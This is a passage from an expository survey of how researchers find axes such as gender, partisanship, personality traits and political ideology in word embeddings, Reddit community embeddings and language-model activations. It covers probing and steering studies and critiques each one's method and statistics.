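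*A Holistic Indicator of Polarization to Measure Online Sexism* (2024) repeats a more serious criticism, which Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst made in 2019. Whoever chooses the words for these tests can pick ones that give the result they want. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had guarded against this by taking their word lists from published psychological studies. Kozlowski and colleagues collected 1,775 pairs of antonyms from the dictionary database WordNet to compare an axis with nearly every opposition in English, not just the ones they thought of.

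*Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* later extended the gender tests beyond English, to Wikipedia text in 82 languages and web text in 75. Its title states the main finding. But the study mostly used translations of the English word lists, which may suit some languages better than others.

### Gender is decodable without leading

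Researchers found all of these axes by looking for them. Kozlowski and colleagues also found that gender accounted for 0.57% of the variation in the Google News embedding, race for 0.48% and class for 0.47%. The first principal component, which is the axis that accounts for the most variation, accounted for 3.65%.

Each word has 300 numbers, so an average direction accounts for 1/300 of the variation, or 0.33%. The correlations show that gender is easy to read from the embedding, but the gender axis accounts for only about 1.7 times as much variation as an average direction, compared with about 11 times for the leading axis.

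The largest components often reflect how frequently words occur. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) examined several public embeddings, including the Google News one, and found that the vectors, the lists of numbers representing each word, have a large part in common. In Google News, the average of all the vectors is about a third as long as a typical word's vector. Mu and Viswanath subtracted this average, ran PCA, and plotted each word's position on the first two components against its frequency. The relationship between the components and frequency was visible in the plot.

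This is a little surprising, because PMI already divides by how common the words are. One possible reason is that the formula holds only approximately and training gives common pairs more weight.

Performance generally improved when Mu and Viswanath deleted the common part and the top three components from the Google News embedding, which suggests that the leading components don't hold most of what the embedding captures about meaning. Agreement with human judgments of word similarity rose on all seven test sets. On one test of sorting concepts into categories such as animals or vehicles, accuracy rose from 72% to 82%.

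A direction that explains little of the variance across a vocabulary can still account for most of the similarity between two particular words. Bolukbasi and colleagues calculated how much of the similarity between two words disappears after removing the gender component from both and rescaling them to length 1. For "softball" and "receptionist", 67% disappeared, because the words have little else in common. Gender could therefore affect a search engine or CV-screening program that used such similarities, even though PCA would rank the gender direction far down the list.

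### Reddit communities placed by their commenters

*Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms* (Waller and Anderson, 2020) applied the same geometry to groups of people. Reddit is a discussion site with thousands of communities, whose names begin with "r/". Waller and Anderson collected all 5.1 billion comments that 34.7 million accounts posted there from 2005 to 2018, and gave each of the 10,006 largest communities a list of 150 numbers. They ignored the text of the comments. Two communities end up close together if unusually many of the same people comment in both, so this is a model of behaviour, like the film recommender.

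Waller and Anderson built social axes much as others had done with words. They started from r/democrats and r/Conservative for partisanship, r/AskWomen and r/AskMen for gender, and r/teenagers and r/RedditForGrownups for age. For each axis, a program then searched all pairs of closely related communities for the nine whose differences were closest in direction to the starting pair's, and they averaged the ten differences. For partisanship, the program added r/askhillarysupporters and r/AskTrumpSupporters, among other pairs. Researchers choose less with this method than with a handwritten list, although the first pair still determines what the program looks for.

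The axes agree well with most outside measures. The positions of occupational communities, such as r/pharmacy and r/Carpentry, correlated at 0.89 with the proportion of men and women in those jobs. Communities' partisan positions correlated at 0.92 with the side they named in their own descriptions. The positions of city communities correlated at only 0.39 with the cities' votes in the 2016 presidential election, but this is a harder test because the people who comment in a city's forum may differ a good deal from its voters.

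A community's position reflects where else its members comment, not what they discuss in it. r/LesbianGamers is about games, but it is 2.2 standard deviations to the left of the average community because its members also comment in left-wing ones. To measure how political a community is, Waller and Anderson added the two ends of each pair instead of subtracting one from the other, which gives a high score to communities close to both. On this measure, r/progressive was 4.4 standard deviations above average and r/LesbianGamers was 1.2 below. Waller and Anderson also warn that a position on the gender axis shows a community's association with masculinity or femininity on Reddit, not how many men and women it has.

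The axes are not always related in the way they are among voters. Masculine communities leaned right, as male voters did in 2016. But communities at the young end of the age axis also leaned right (age and left-wing position had a correlation of 0.37), whereas Americans under 30 voted for Hillary Clinton by 58% to 28%. Someone who used their knowledge of the electorate to name the partisan axis would probably have got its connection with age backwards.

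Waller and Anderson also grouped the communities by a standard clustering method that used no seed pairs, then checked where each group fell on the three axes. By chance, a fifth of any group should be in the most feminine fifth of all communities. The share was 77% in the group about personal matters and 73% in one of the groups about hobbies. In the group about cars, 45% were in the most masculine fifth. Age, gender and politics therefore correspond to some of the main divisions in who comments where. This is better evidence than the word embeddings provide, because the clustering method was given no information about gender. It doesn't show that gender is a leading axis, since the groups also differ in topic and clustering doesn't measure how much of the variance gender accounts for.

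People's political comments were also concentrated on one side. The most left-wing communities accounted for 8% of all political discussion on Reddit, but people who commented in them made an average of 44% of their political comments there. Part of this concentration results from the method, which places communities together because they share commenters.

### Parties in parliamentary speech

Researchers can use legislators' speeches to examine the leading components without choosing any pairs. Rheault and Cochrane (2019), in *Word Embeddings for the Analysis of Ideological Placement in Parliamentary Corpora*, trained word embeddings on debates from Britain, Canada (1901 to 2018) and the United States, and added an indicator for the speaker's party. Each party gets its own list of numbers, which the model uses along with the surrounding words to predict what a speaker says. If members of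 one party say "workers" where members of another would say "taxpayers", training moves the two parties' lists apart.

The model's input includes each speaker's party, but not whether that party is on the left or the right. An analyst can run PCA on the parties' lists alone and see how the first component orders the parties. Each parliament has only a few parties, so the analyst can also inspect every party's position.

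Rheault and Cochrane compared their placements with codings of party manifestos, surveys of experts and measures based on roll-call votes, and concluded that the embeddings capture ideology. The manifestos and expert surveys are the more useful checks, because roll-call votes, like parliamentary speech, reflect whether a party is in government.

Hirst (2014) had already raised this problem for programs that classify speeches by ideology. Hirst's team found reason to think that such programs may mostly pick up the language of attack and defence, which parties use because they are in opposition or government, whatever their politics. The leading component of parliamentary speech could then be the same government–opposition axis that Spirling and McLean found in British votes. Parties that have moved between government and opposition can be used to test this. If a party's position jumps each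 time it enters or leaves office, the axis depends heavily on the party's role. If its position stays the same, ideology is the better explanation.

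## Personality in adjectives and everyday writing

Psychologists were using factor analysis on words that describe people long before word2vec existed. They start from the lexical hypothesis, which is that speakers will have found a word for any difference between people that matters in everyday life. A dictionary should therefore contain a rough inventory of human personality. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert listed almost 18,000 English terms for describing people. Many overlap, so psychologists look for a few axes that summarise them.

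### How ratings of adjectives became the Big Five

In the traditional method, people rate how well each adjective describes themselves or someone they know. The ratings form a behaviour matrix with a column for each adjective. Researchers then run PCA or factor analysis, a similar method that models only the variation the columns share. In 1934 Thurstone collected ratings on 60 adjectives from 1,300 people and found that five factors were enough to account for them. Later researchers with longer lists also settled on five factors. These are the Big Five, which Kosinski and colleagues predicted from Facebook Likes.

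| Trait | Adjectives at the high end | Adjectives at the low end |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | talkative, energetic, bold | shy, quiet, reserved |
| Agreeableness | kind, cooperative, warm | cold, rude, selfish |
| Conscientiousness | organized, thorough, efficient | careless, sloppy, negligent |
| Neuroticism (reversed: emotional stability) | anxious, moody, jealous | relaxed, unexcitable |
| Openness (or intellect) | creative, philosophical, imaginative | unimaginative, shallow |

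In *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, Cutler and Condon (2022) reanalysed a 1996 data set in which 583 people rated themselves, someone they knew, or both on 435 adjectives. Five components together account for 22.4% of the variation in the ratings. The rest is a mixture of smaller traits, personal quirks and noise.

The last two components are much weaker than the first. Before rotation, the first accounts for about 7.1% of the variation and the fifth for about 2.2%. Varimax rotation, which the original researchers used, evens this out to about 6.0% and 2.7%. When Cutler and Condon kept only three components, these were almost the same as agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness in the five-component version, with congruences of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.94. (The congruence of two axes is the sum of the products of their weights on each adjective, rescaled so that identical patterns give 1.) Neuroticism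 and openness are therefore the traits most likely to fail to appear when someone repeats the analysis with other data.

### Replacing the raters with a language model

A language model can represent each adjective as a list of numbers without human ratings. In a doctoral thesis at Boston University, *Language modeling for personality prediction*, Cutler (2021) tried this with RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words.

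His first attempts failed. He put each of Thurstone's adjectives into the sentence "I am a ___ person" and factored the activations for the adjective. The leading factors separated rare, old-fashioned words such as "peevish" and "haughty" from the rest, much as word frequency affects the leading components of word embeddings. When he instead used activations representing the whole sentence, the factors separated compound words from the rest.

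He then gave RoBERTa the sentence "My personality can be described as [blank] and [adjective]" to complete. The activations at the blank hold information about which words would fit there, so two adjectives produce similar activations if similar words would fit beside them. Factoring these activations gave two clear factors. With a list of 1,005 adjectives, the first ran from "affable", "tolerant" and "gracious" to "vindictive", "callous" and "narcissistic". The second ran from "animated", "zany" and "exuberant" to "methodical", "formal" and "restrained". The first two factors accounted for 29.4% of the variation, as much as the next eight combined.

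Cutler had expected the Big Five, but he matched his two factors to alpha and beta. The psychologist John Digman had found these in 1997 by factoring the correlations among Big Five scores from 14 studies. Alpha combines agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, and Digman suggested that it reflects how well a person has been socialised. Beta combines extraversion and openness, which he linked to personal growth. A study of forager–farmers in the Bolivian Amazon also supported only two factors.

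Using the sentence with the blank, Cutler got nearly the same two axes from two lists with no words in common, one of 143 basic adjectives and one of 881 advanced ones (the correlations were 0.96 and 0.93). But he chose that sentence because it brought out personality after two other methods had not. The result shows that the leading axes describe personality in a representation built to contain little else, not that they do so in RoBERTa's representation of adjectives generally. When he used a multilingual model to factor English adjectives together with their Spanish translations, the first factor separated the two languages, and the personality factors came second and third.

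Cutler and Condon repeated the exercise with DeBERTa, a newer model, and the 435 adjectives from the 1996 ratings. They put each adjective into the sentence "Those close to me say I have a [blank] [blank] and [adjective] personality" and used the resulting 1,024 numbers per adjective in place of the ratings. They recovered three of the human components, which they identified as agreeableness (congruence 0.89), extraversion (0.79) and conscientiousness (0.79). Only agreeableness fell within the range they had adopted for fair similarity, 0.85 to 0.94. Neuroticism and openness did not emerge as separate axes in any of the 18 language models they tried.

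The difference between two axes and three is smaller than it looks, because the thesis also reports a third factor in its longest list. That factor runs from "steely" and "competitive" to "languid" and "whimsical". Cutler and Condon's third component runs from "exacting", "strict" and "decisive" to "lax", "gullible" and "naive". Both seem to contrast toughness with softness, which is only part of what psychologists mean by conscientiousness.

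### Why another study found all five

Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, report finding all five traits. They gave Llama and other models 208 personal stories and asked for one adjective to describe each story's author. For each of 100 adjectives, they recorded the log probability that the model would answer with it, which produced a table with a row for each story and a column for each adjective.

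Common words get higher probabilities whatever the story. The average log-probability was −5.7 for "introverted" and −20.0 for "unenvious", so Suh and colleagues subtracted each adjective's average before running singular value decomposition (SVD). The first five components accounted for 74.3% of the variation, and each component after the fifth accounted for clearly less. The researchers matched the five, in order, to extraversion, openness, agreeableness, neuroticism and conscientiousness.

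However, the stories came from GPT-4, which other researchers had told to play characters with prescribed Big Five traits. It wrote ten stories for each of the 32 possible combinations of high and low traits. The researchers then dropped stories that mentioned the traits explicitly, which left 208. In this design, the five traits are the main differences between the characters and are almost uncorrelated with one another. The 100 adjectives came from a list that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had drawn up as markers of the Big Five. The five traits were therefore built into both the rows and the columns of the table.

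| Study | Rows of the table | Adjectives | Axes identified | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings from 1996 | 899 ratings of people | 435 | Big Five | 22.4% for five |
| Cutler | 1,024 numbers from RoBERTa | up to 1,005 | alpha and beta | 29.4% for two |
| Cutler and Condon | 1,024 numbers from DeBERTa | 435 | three of the Big Five | 41.9% for three (average of eight sentences) |
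| Suh and colleagues | 208 stories by GPT-4 | 100 | Big Five | 74.3% for five |

The shares are not comparable because the tables contain different kinds of variation. Human ratings include each rater's idiosyncrasies, while the stories vary mainly in the ways GPT-4 was told to vary them.

Even with this help, the components mix traits. The adjective with the highest weight on the "extraversion" component is "careless". On the "openness" component, the adjectives with the highest weights are "anxious", "introverted", "withdrawn" and "distrustful", while "creative" and "daring" are at the other end.

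The study is better evidence that the traits are decodable than that five axes emerge by themselves. With the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, the sign of a story's position on the matching component correctly classified 73 to 91% of test stories, depending on the trait. The model evidently represented what kind of character GPT-4 had been playing. Testing whether the five axes emerge by themselves would require stories by real people who were not selected for their personalities.

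### The good–bad axis

Cutler and Condon's first component resembles agreeableness, since "amiable", "sincere", "generous" and "kind" have some of the highest weights. But "intelligent" has a weight of 0.77, almost as high as "kind" at 0.78. Both words are compliments, although intelligence has little to do with being agreeable.

Adjectives line up by how favourable they are, a pattern psychologists call the evaluation factor. *The general factor of personality (GFP) in natural language* (2025) looked for this pattern using language models and three sets of trait words from classic studies. The general factor from the models ran along a continuum of socially desirable traits and correlated at 0.86 with the general factor in the original data.

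Such an axis may appear in human ratings because good qualities really do tend to occur in the same people, or because people rate themselves and their friends too favourably. A language model could learn the second pattern from the text it is trained on. Someone who recommends a colleague as "kind and reliable" will probably add another compliment, so the model is likely to fill a blank next to "kind" with a word of praise such as "intelligent", whether or not kind people are in fact more intelligent. The correlation of 0.86 shows that the axis is much the same in both kinds of data, but it doesn't show which of these causes produces it.

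Grouping the words instead of factoring them also picks up how favourable or unfavourable they are. Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025), in *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, sorted the embeddings of 2,818 trait adjectives into six clusters. The tightest cluster contained negative words such as "unlovable", "incompetent" and "unintelligent". These words also share prefixes, and Bouguettaya and Stuart suspect that basic features of the words partly explain the cluster.

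They then counted adjectives in a million Reddit comments. In most communities, a single cluster of negative words accounted for over 83% of the adjectives used, so the clusters hardly distinguished the communities. Groups of adjectives based on the Big Five distinguished them better. For example, language about conscientiousness was most common in a community about attention-deficit disorder. This is evidence that the Big Five are more useful for describing these communities. It is weak evidence about what structure language contains, because clustering forces every word into exactly one group and the researchers settled on six groups by trial and error.

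### Traits from Facebook messages

Descriptions of personality are only a small part of what people write. In *Latent human traits in the language of social media*, Kulkarni, Kern and colleagues (2018) used Facebook status updates, whatever their subject, from 49,139 Americans who had each written at least 1,000 words. They built a table of users by words, like the one for Likes but with words in place of liked pages. They derived factors from this table without using any questionnaire data.

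One test of how many factors to keep suggested three, but Kulkarni and colleagues kept five to allow a fair comparison with the Big Five. Their five factors differ from the Big Five and, taken together, correlate most strongly with extraversion and openness. One distinguishes people who write about life, love and happiness from people who write about school, work and the weekend. High scorers say they have a rich vocabulary, and they like TED talks and the Dalai Lama. Another factor seems to capture being a teenager. A third consists largely of swear words and correlates with low conscientiousness and low satisfaction with life.

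Some of the factors had little to do with personality. Before rotation, several featured phrases such as "paste this" and "status update", which come from chain messages that users copied to their own pages. Rotation mostly confined these phrases to one factor. Scores on the other four factors were fairly stable from one six-month period to the next, but scores on this one were not. Kulkarni and colleagues think this factor reflects being new to Facebook.

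They then compared how well the factors and a 20-question Big Five test predicted other facts about the users. The figures are correlations, except the one for Likes, which is an AUC.

| Outcome | Age and sex | Big Five test | Five language factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes, average of 20 categories | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Income | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| IQ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Number of friends | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
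| Depression | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Satisfaction with life | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

The language factors did better on Likes, income and IQ, and the questionnaire did better on the rest. This may be partly due to how each outcome was measured. Depression and life satisfaction were also measured by questionnaire, and people who describe themselves gloomily on one form will probably do so on another. Likes and the messages both come from Facebook, which may have helped the language factors.

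The language factors also contain much information about age and sex. Age and sex alone had a correlation of 0.28 with income, but adding them to the factors raised the factors' correlation only from 0.36 to 0.38. When Kulkarni and colleagues removed the influence of age and sex from the data and fitted the factors again, a new factor appeared with words such as "india" and "world-cup". So the main axes of everyday writing describe real and mostly lasting differences between people, but these include age, vocabulary and nationality as well as temperament.

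### How people differ, or what words mean

Kulkarni's table has a row for each person, so its axes have to reflect differences between people, whatever their cause. Cutler and Condon's tables don't include individual people, so their axes may show only which adjectives have similar meanings, rather than describe personality.

Cutler and Condon argue that human ratings mostly reflect meaning too. Of the 94,395 correlations between pairs of adjectives, 75.1% had the same sign in DeBERTa as in the ratings, and most of the mismatches involved correlations close to zero. The correlations in DeBERTa were also about three times as large on average (0.25 compared with 0.09). They conclude that language models and ratings show the same structure of meaning, but that the ratings are much noisier. They concede that much of this "noise" is probably the individual differences that psychologists want to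 study.

A similar argument took place in the 1970s, when Roy D'Andrade and Richard Shweder proposed that personality ratings reveal more about which words the rater thinks belong together than about the person rated. The argument has revived because language models make similarity of meaning easy to measure. For each question in a Big Five questionnaire, *Rethinking psychometrics through LLMs* identified the other question whose answers correlated most strongly with it. In 82% of cases, that question was among the three most similar in wording. For a questionnaire about depression, anxiety and stress, the figure was 95%. *What are we really measuring?* treats such findings as a serious problem for psychology, because a program with no emotional life can reproduce patterns that researchers had attributed to emotions.

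In *semanticfa*, Yanitski and Westbury (2026) ran the most direct comparison for the Big Five. They computed an embedding for each of 50 questionnaire statements and factored the similarities between the embeddings, then separately factored the answers of 874,434 people. The similarity between two statements' embeddings correlated at 0.46 with how alike people answered them, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation between pairs. The embedding factors matched the human factors best for openness (congruence of 0.92) and worst for agreeableness (0.52).

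The wording factors recovered agreeableness poorly because two of them mixed statements about extraversion and agreeableness, which both describe friendly behaviour towards other people. People's answers separate the two traits more clearly, presumably because respondents know that some sociable people are unkind and some kind people are shy.

Statements with opposite meanings cause another mismatch between embeddings and people's answers. Someone who agrees with "I am the life of the party" will usually disagree with "I don't talk a lot", so the answers correlate negatively. The statements' embeddings reflect their shared subject, sociability, but largely fail to reflect their opposite meanings. Pairs of statements with opposite meanings about the same trait had an average similarity of 0.58, almost the same as the 0.57 for pairs about different traits. Reversing the sign of every number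 in one statement's embedding doesn't solve this, because it also reverses everything the statement has in common with ordinary sentences.

Wording also doesn't reflect connections that arise in people's lives or bodies. Yanitski and Westbury cite a study of 145 psychiatric symptoms in which insomnia and physical complaints formed one factor in patients' answers but not in the wording. The meaning of "insomnia" doesn't imply an upset stomach. In *SEMbeddings*, Feraco and Toffalini (2025) note more generally that language models cannot directly detect social, environmental or genetic reasons why two answers correlate.

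Models may still pick up some of these connections indirectly, because people write about them. *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* (Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI and humans could predict the correlations between 249 pairs of statements, such as "I am an extraordinary person" and "I am easily discouraged". Because these two statements differ in meaning, predicting their correlation takes some idea of what people are like.

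| Who predicted | Average error of an individual prediction | Correlation of median predictions with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 254 lay people | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| 272 psychologists and other behavioural scientists | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| PersonalityMap | 0.07 | 0.91 |

GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, both from 2024, made smaller errors than most individual experts. But the median answers of either group of people ranked the pairs more accurately. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the language models were good at estimating how large such correlations usually are, while people were better at judging which ones are larger.

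PersonalityMap did best, but its developers trained it on almost a million correlations measured in real people, so it had learned how answers go together as well as what the statements mean. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) describes a similar model, which Wulff and Mata trained on 200,000 pairs of statements with their measured correlations. When such a model predicts answers well, we can't conclude that the wording alone determined them.

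Wording can determine which statements group together without determining who agrees with them. Almost everyone who understands English will give similar answers to "I talk a lot" and "I am talkative", so the correlation between the two is not evidence about human nature. But some people will agree with both and others with neither, and we can only find out which by asking them.

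## Political views and demographics inside language models

Members of Congress are a convenient test case for language models. The web contains a lot of text about them, and political scientists have calculated a NOMINATE score for each one from roll-call votes. Researchers can therefore check whether the activations of a model trained on text predict how a politician votes.

### Predicting votes from a name

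For *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) wrote 552 prompts, one for each member of the 2019–2021 Congress and one for the president. Each prompt asked for a statement by the named politician and supplied the opening words of the answer, "In 2019, [name] said that". They gave the prompts to three 7-billion-parameter models that had been post-trained as assistants: Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b.

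Each model has 32 layers of 32 attention heads, units that bring in information from earlier words in the text. Kim and colleagues fitted a separate linear probe to each of the 1,024 heads. They fitted the probes on half of the politicians and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The table gives the rank correlation for the best head in each model. Rank correlation compares the order of the predictions with the order of the true scores.

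| What the probe had to predict | Llama 2 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOMINATE score | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| NOMINATE score, with a non-linear probe | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.872 |
| Score cubed | 0.842 | 0.841 | 0.860 |
| Sine of ten times the score | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.558 |
| Scores shuffled among the politicians | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.156 |

Non-linear probes brought no consistent gain, which suggests that any information the heads contain about these scores is linear. The other rows test whether a probe could have found almost any label in so many activations. With shuffled scores, the best of the 1,024 heads reaches about 0.15 by chance. Applying the sine to the scores systematically scrambles the order of the politicians, and the probes do much worse. Cubing the scores keeps the order, so the rank correlation hardly changes. But the share of variance the probes explain falls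 from about 0.82 to 0.61, so the activations fit the original spacing of the scores better than the cubed spacing.

Party, rather than detailed knowledge of each politician's votes, accounts for most of the 0.85 correlation. Suppose a probe put every Democrat to the left of every Republican and ordered the members of each party at random. With two equally large parties, the rank correlation would already be 0.75. If the predictions also had a correlation of *w* with the scores inside each party, the total would be 0.75 + 0.25*w*. For Llama 2's best head, *w* would be only about 0.42. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised the overall correlation to between 0.864 and 0.885, or a *w* of roughly 0.46 to 0.54. The probes therefore seem to detect some differences within parties, but much less reliably than they detect party.

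### From politicians to newspapers and foreign parties

The models might also have memorised facts about particular politicians, or even their published scores. To check for something more general, Kim and colleagues gave the models the names of 400 American news outlets and applied the same probes without refitting them. The predictions correlated with Ad Fontes Media's ratings of the outlets' bias at 0.80 in Llama 2, 0.76 in Mistral and 0.72 in Vicuna. This is better evidence of a shared left–right direction than the original test, because memorising politicians' scores would not help a model predict a news outlet's bias.

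The same probes were less accurate outside the United States. For 411 political parties there, Llama 2's predictions correlated at 0.53 with positions calculated from the parties' manifestos. The correlation was above 0.84 in New Zealand, Australia, Canada and Britain, but weak or negative in some other countries. X's rating factor also matched left and right well in some countries and poorly in others. An axis based on American politics may describe politics elsewhere poorly, and the model's training data may also have included less about those parties.

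Kim and colleagues then used the probes to steer the models. They added a multiple of each probe's weights to the output of the most predictive heads at every word the model generated, and asked the models for statements on nine issues, such as abortion and gun control. GPT-4o rated the slant of the 1,134 resulting texts. On a sample of 21, its ratings correlated at 0.95 with the average rating of ten people from across the political spectrum. When they steered at least 64 heads, the steering strength correlated with the slant at 0.61 in Llama 2, 0.40 in Mistral and 0.38 in Vicuna. Steering also shifted the slant of statements about a car workers' strike that took place after Llama 2's training data ended, so the model can't have been repeating what partisans had written about that strike. At still higher strengths, most of the output became incoherent.

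An accurate probe does not prove that a model uses the information the probe detects. A head in Llama 2's layer 26 predicted NOMINATE scores at 0.84, almost as well as the best head in the model. Yet steering the heads in layers 22 to 32 had practically no effect on slant (the correlation was −0.02), whereas steering heads in earlier layers did change it (0.54). The later heads contain political information that apparently has little effect on the model's output. This may be partly because few layers remain to act on a change made so late in the network.

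### Party in 190,491 tweets

A prompt with a politician's name tests what the model has learned about that person. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) instead gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 190,491 tweets written by sitting members of Congress from 2016 to 2023, without their names. For each tweet, Tam recorded each layer's 4,096 activations at the last word, then trained a probe on each layer to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones.

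The probes did little better than chance in the first few layers. By layer 14 the AUC had passed 0.92, and it changed little after that. Tam studied layer 18 more closely and reports an AUC of 0.945 there, or 0.935 on held-out tweets. So the probe puts a random Republican tweet to the right of a random Democratic one about 94% of the time.

Two other methods did much worse. Tam subtracted the average activations for Democratic tweets from the average for Republican ones and used the difference as the direction, which gave an AUC of 0.715. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time.

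The first gap can arise even when a model represents partisanship along only one dimension, so it doesn't establish Tam's conclusion that the model uses several, though that conclusion may be true. Suppose one activation equals the author's party (+1 or −1) plus a large number that depends on the tweet's topic, and a second activation equals the topic number alone. The party averages differ only on the first activation, so the difference of averages picks up all the noise from the topic. A trained probe can subtract the second activation from the first and recover the party exactly. The gap therefore shows that the line joining the two averages contains a lot of variation unrelated to party, which a probe can learn to cancel.

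The second gap is between an AUC and a share of correct answers. If the probe's scores follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.935 corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 85%, still far above 64.4%. Tam points out that many tweets have no partisan content, such as Rand Paul's Festivus greetings every December, and that these lower accuracy more than AUC. But they can't explain the whole gap. If the model classified every informative tweet correctly and guessed on the others, about 71% of the tweets would have to be uninformative for its accuracy to be 64.4%, and then no probe could get an AUC above about 0.75.

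The activations must therefore contain more information about party than can be seen in the model's answers. But Tam's probe had an advantage, because it learned from a huge number of labelled tweets while the model answered without any examples. The probe could have learned habits of particular members, such as a favourite slogan or a way of signing off. Tam does not report whether each member's tweets were kept entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. If they weren't, some of the probe's success may come from recognising individual members.

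### Removing the partisan direction

Tam also changed the activations along the probe's direction in layer 18 while the model completed 150 short prompts. When steered left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with comprehensive insurance for every American; when steered right, it produced "a nightmare for taxpayers", attributed to a Republican congressman. Several completions contained invented quotations like this, usually attributed to a real person on the side the model was steered toward. For a prompt about where to move in the United States, steering left produced Austin and Portland, and steering right produced Oklahoma City and Omaha. Recommendations for cars and home energy hardly changed.

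Tam gives examples of these effects but no success rates, and some of the examples don't fit. Both directions produced opposition to repealing Obamacare. In the leftward completion, Barack Obama warned against adding judges to the Supreme Court, while the rightward completion included an explanation that adding them would be constitutional.

Removing the direction altogether gave mixed results. The prompt "Bernie Sanders represents" produced a neutral biography. But the model still described Medicare for All as a step back for patients and doctors, a conservative view, and still predicted a public health crisis if Obamacare were repealed, a liberal one. Tam suggests that the remaining slant may be spread throughout the model, that partisanship may occupy more than one dimension, or that later layers may restore what was removed at layer 18. These explanations are compatible, and all of them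 imply that a direction can be good enough to identify party without containing everything the model has learned about it.

A further analysis supports the idea that the direction combines several things. Tam trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, in this case at most 64 out of 32,768. Of the ten features that counted most towards party, five matched recognisable political themes. One responded to Republican complaints about the tax authority, border enforcement and censorship, and another to Democratic tweets about voting rights. Others had no clear partisan meaning, such as one that responded to angry tweets from either party.

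### Other tasks and other models

If the direction found from politicians' names is a general representation of ideology, it should also affect tasks other than writing opinions. *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) tested this on three such tasks. Zhang's master's thesis (2026) extended the work, using Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

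In one task, the models labelled 240 statements liberal or conservative. Llama 2 labelled more of them conservative when steered to the left and more of them liberal when steered to the right. The correlation between steering strength and the average label ranged from −0.72 to −0.99, depending on how many heads Zhang steered, though each correlation rests on only seven steering strengths. Zhang compares Llama 2's behaviour to that of a person with strong views who sees the centre as the other side. Qwen mostly behaved like Llama 2, but Llama 3.1 mostly did the opposite and labelled more statements liberal when steered to the left. Steering may simply have made that model more likely to answer "liberal".

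Steering barely changed the models' simulated votes. When told to answer as a liberal, every model chose Joe Biden over Donald Trump at every steering strength. When told to answer as a conservative, the models behaved erratically, and steering Llama 2 to the right made a vote for Biden more likely. The instruction to answer as a liberal or a conservative may outweigh the steering, or the choice of candidate may depend on other information in the model. In the remaining task, which was to rewrite statements neutrally, leftward steering added phrases such as "systemic oppression", and strong rightward steering made the text incoherent.

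Zhang also applied the text-based direction to pictures, using Qwen3-VL, a model that processes both text and images. The average score for each official portrait of a member of Congress correlated with the member's NOMINATE score at 0.54. For pictures that members had posted on Twitter, the correlation was 0.58. The model may recognise many of the faces, in which case the portraits test much the same thing as the names did.

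Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, asked why some models adopt a political role more easily than others. They gave Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-8b 126 political statements under nine prompts that varied the model's assigned role and the arguments it received. Gemma could answer as a liberal or a conservative, but Llama often refused to answer when told to be conservative, particularly on disputed social issues. Steering could also shift Gemma further, lowering its probability of a liberal answer from nearly 100% to 45%, compared with 96% to 80% for Llama.

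Kabir and colleagues explain the difference by "ideological depth". Using other groups' published sparse autoencoders, they found that an average statement activated 7.3 times as many features in Gemma as in Llama. They attribute Llama's refusals to a lack of ability rather than to principle. They also report that removing a core political feature shifted Gemma's reasoning consistently across related topics but made Llama refuse more often.

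The ratio of 7.3 is weaker evidence than it seems because it includes every feature that responded to a political statement, whether or not the feature concerns politics. When Kabir and colleagues counted only features that were more active for one side's answers, Gemma had between 334 and 368 and Llama had between 157 and 167, so the ratio was closer to two. The number of active features also depends on how the autoencoder was trained, and Llama's came from the base model, not the assistant they were testing.

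Tam's results are further evidence against the idea that Llama lacks the relevant representation. In Llama 3.1 8B, Tam's probe distinguished the parties with an AUC of 0.935, and steering the model to the right produced fluent conservative arguments. Its refusals could instead come from post-training that taught it to avoid contentious topics. Comparing it with its base model would be a good way to test this.

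### How much of the variation is political

Kim and colleagues, Tam and Zhang all looked for the direction that best predicted political labels. Their results show that ideology can be decoded, but not that it is a leading axis.

Tam's figures give a rough upper limit on party's share of the variation. If the two parties' scores follow equally wide bell curves, an AUC of 0.715 means that the party averages are about 0.8 standard deviations apart along the line that joins them. With equal numbers of tweets from each party, party accounts for 0.4² / (1 + 0.4²), or about 14%, of the variation along that line. The averages don't differ in any direction at right angles to the line, so party's share of the variation in all 4,096 dimensions must be below 14%. It is probably far below that, even though politicians wrote all of these texts, and would presumably be smaller still in a sample of ordinary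 writing.

Kabir and colleagues found a dominant factor that accounted for 58% of the variation in Gemma's answers to political statements. But they analysed the answers, not the model's activations. Eight of the nine prompts also assigned a political role or supplied an argument for one side, so the main difference between the answers was bound to be left against right.

### What models infer about their users

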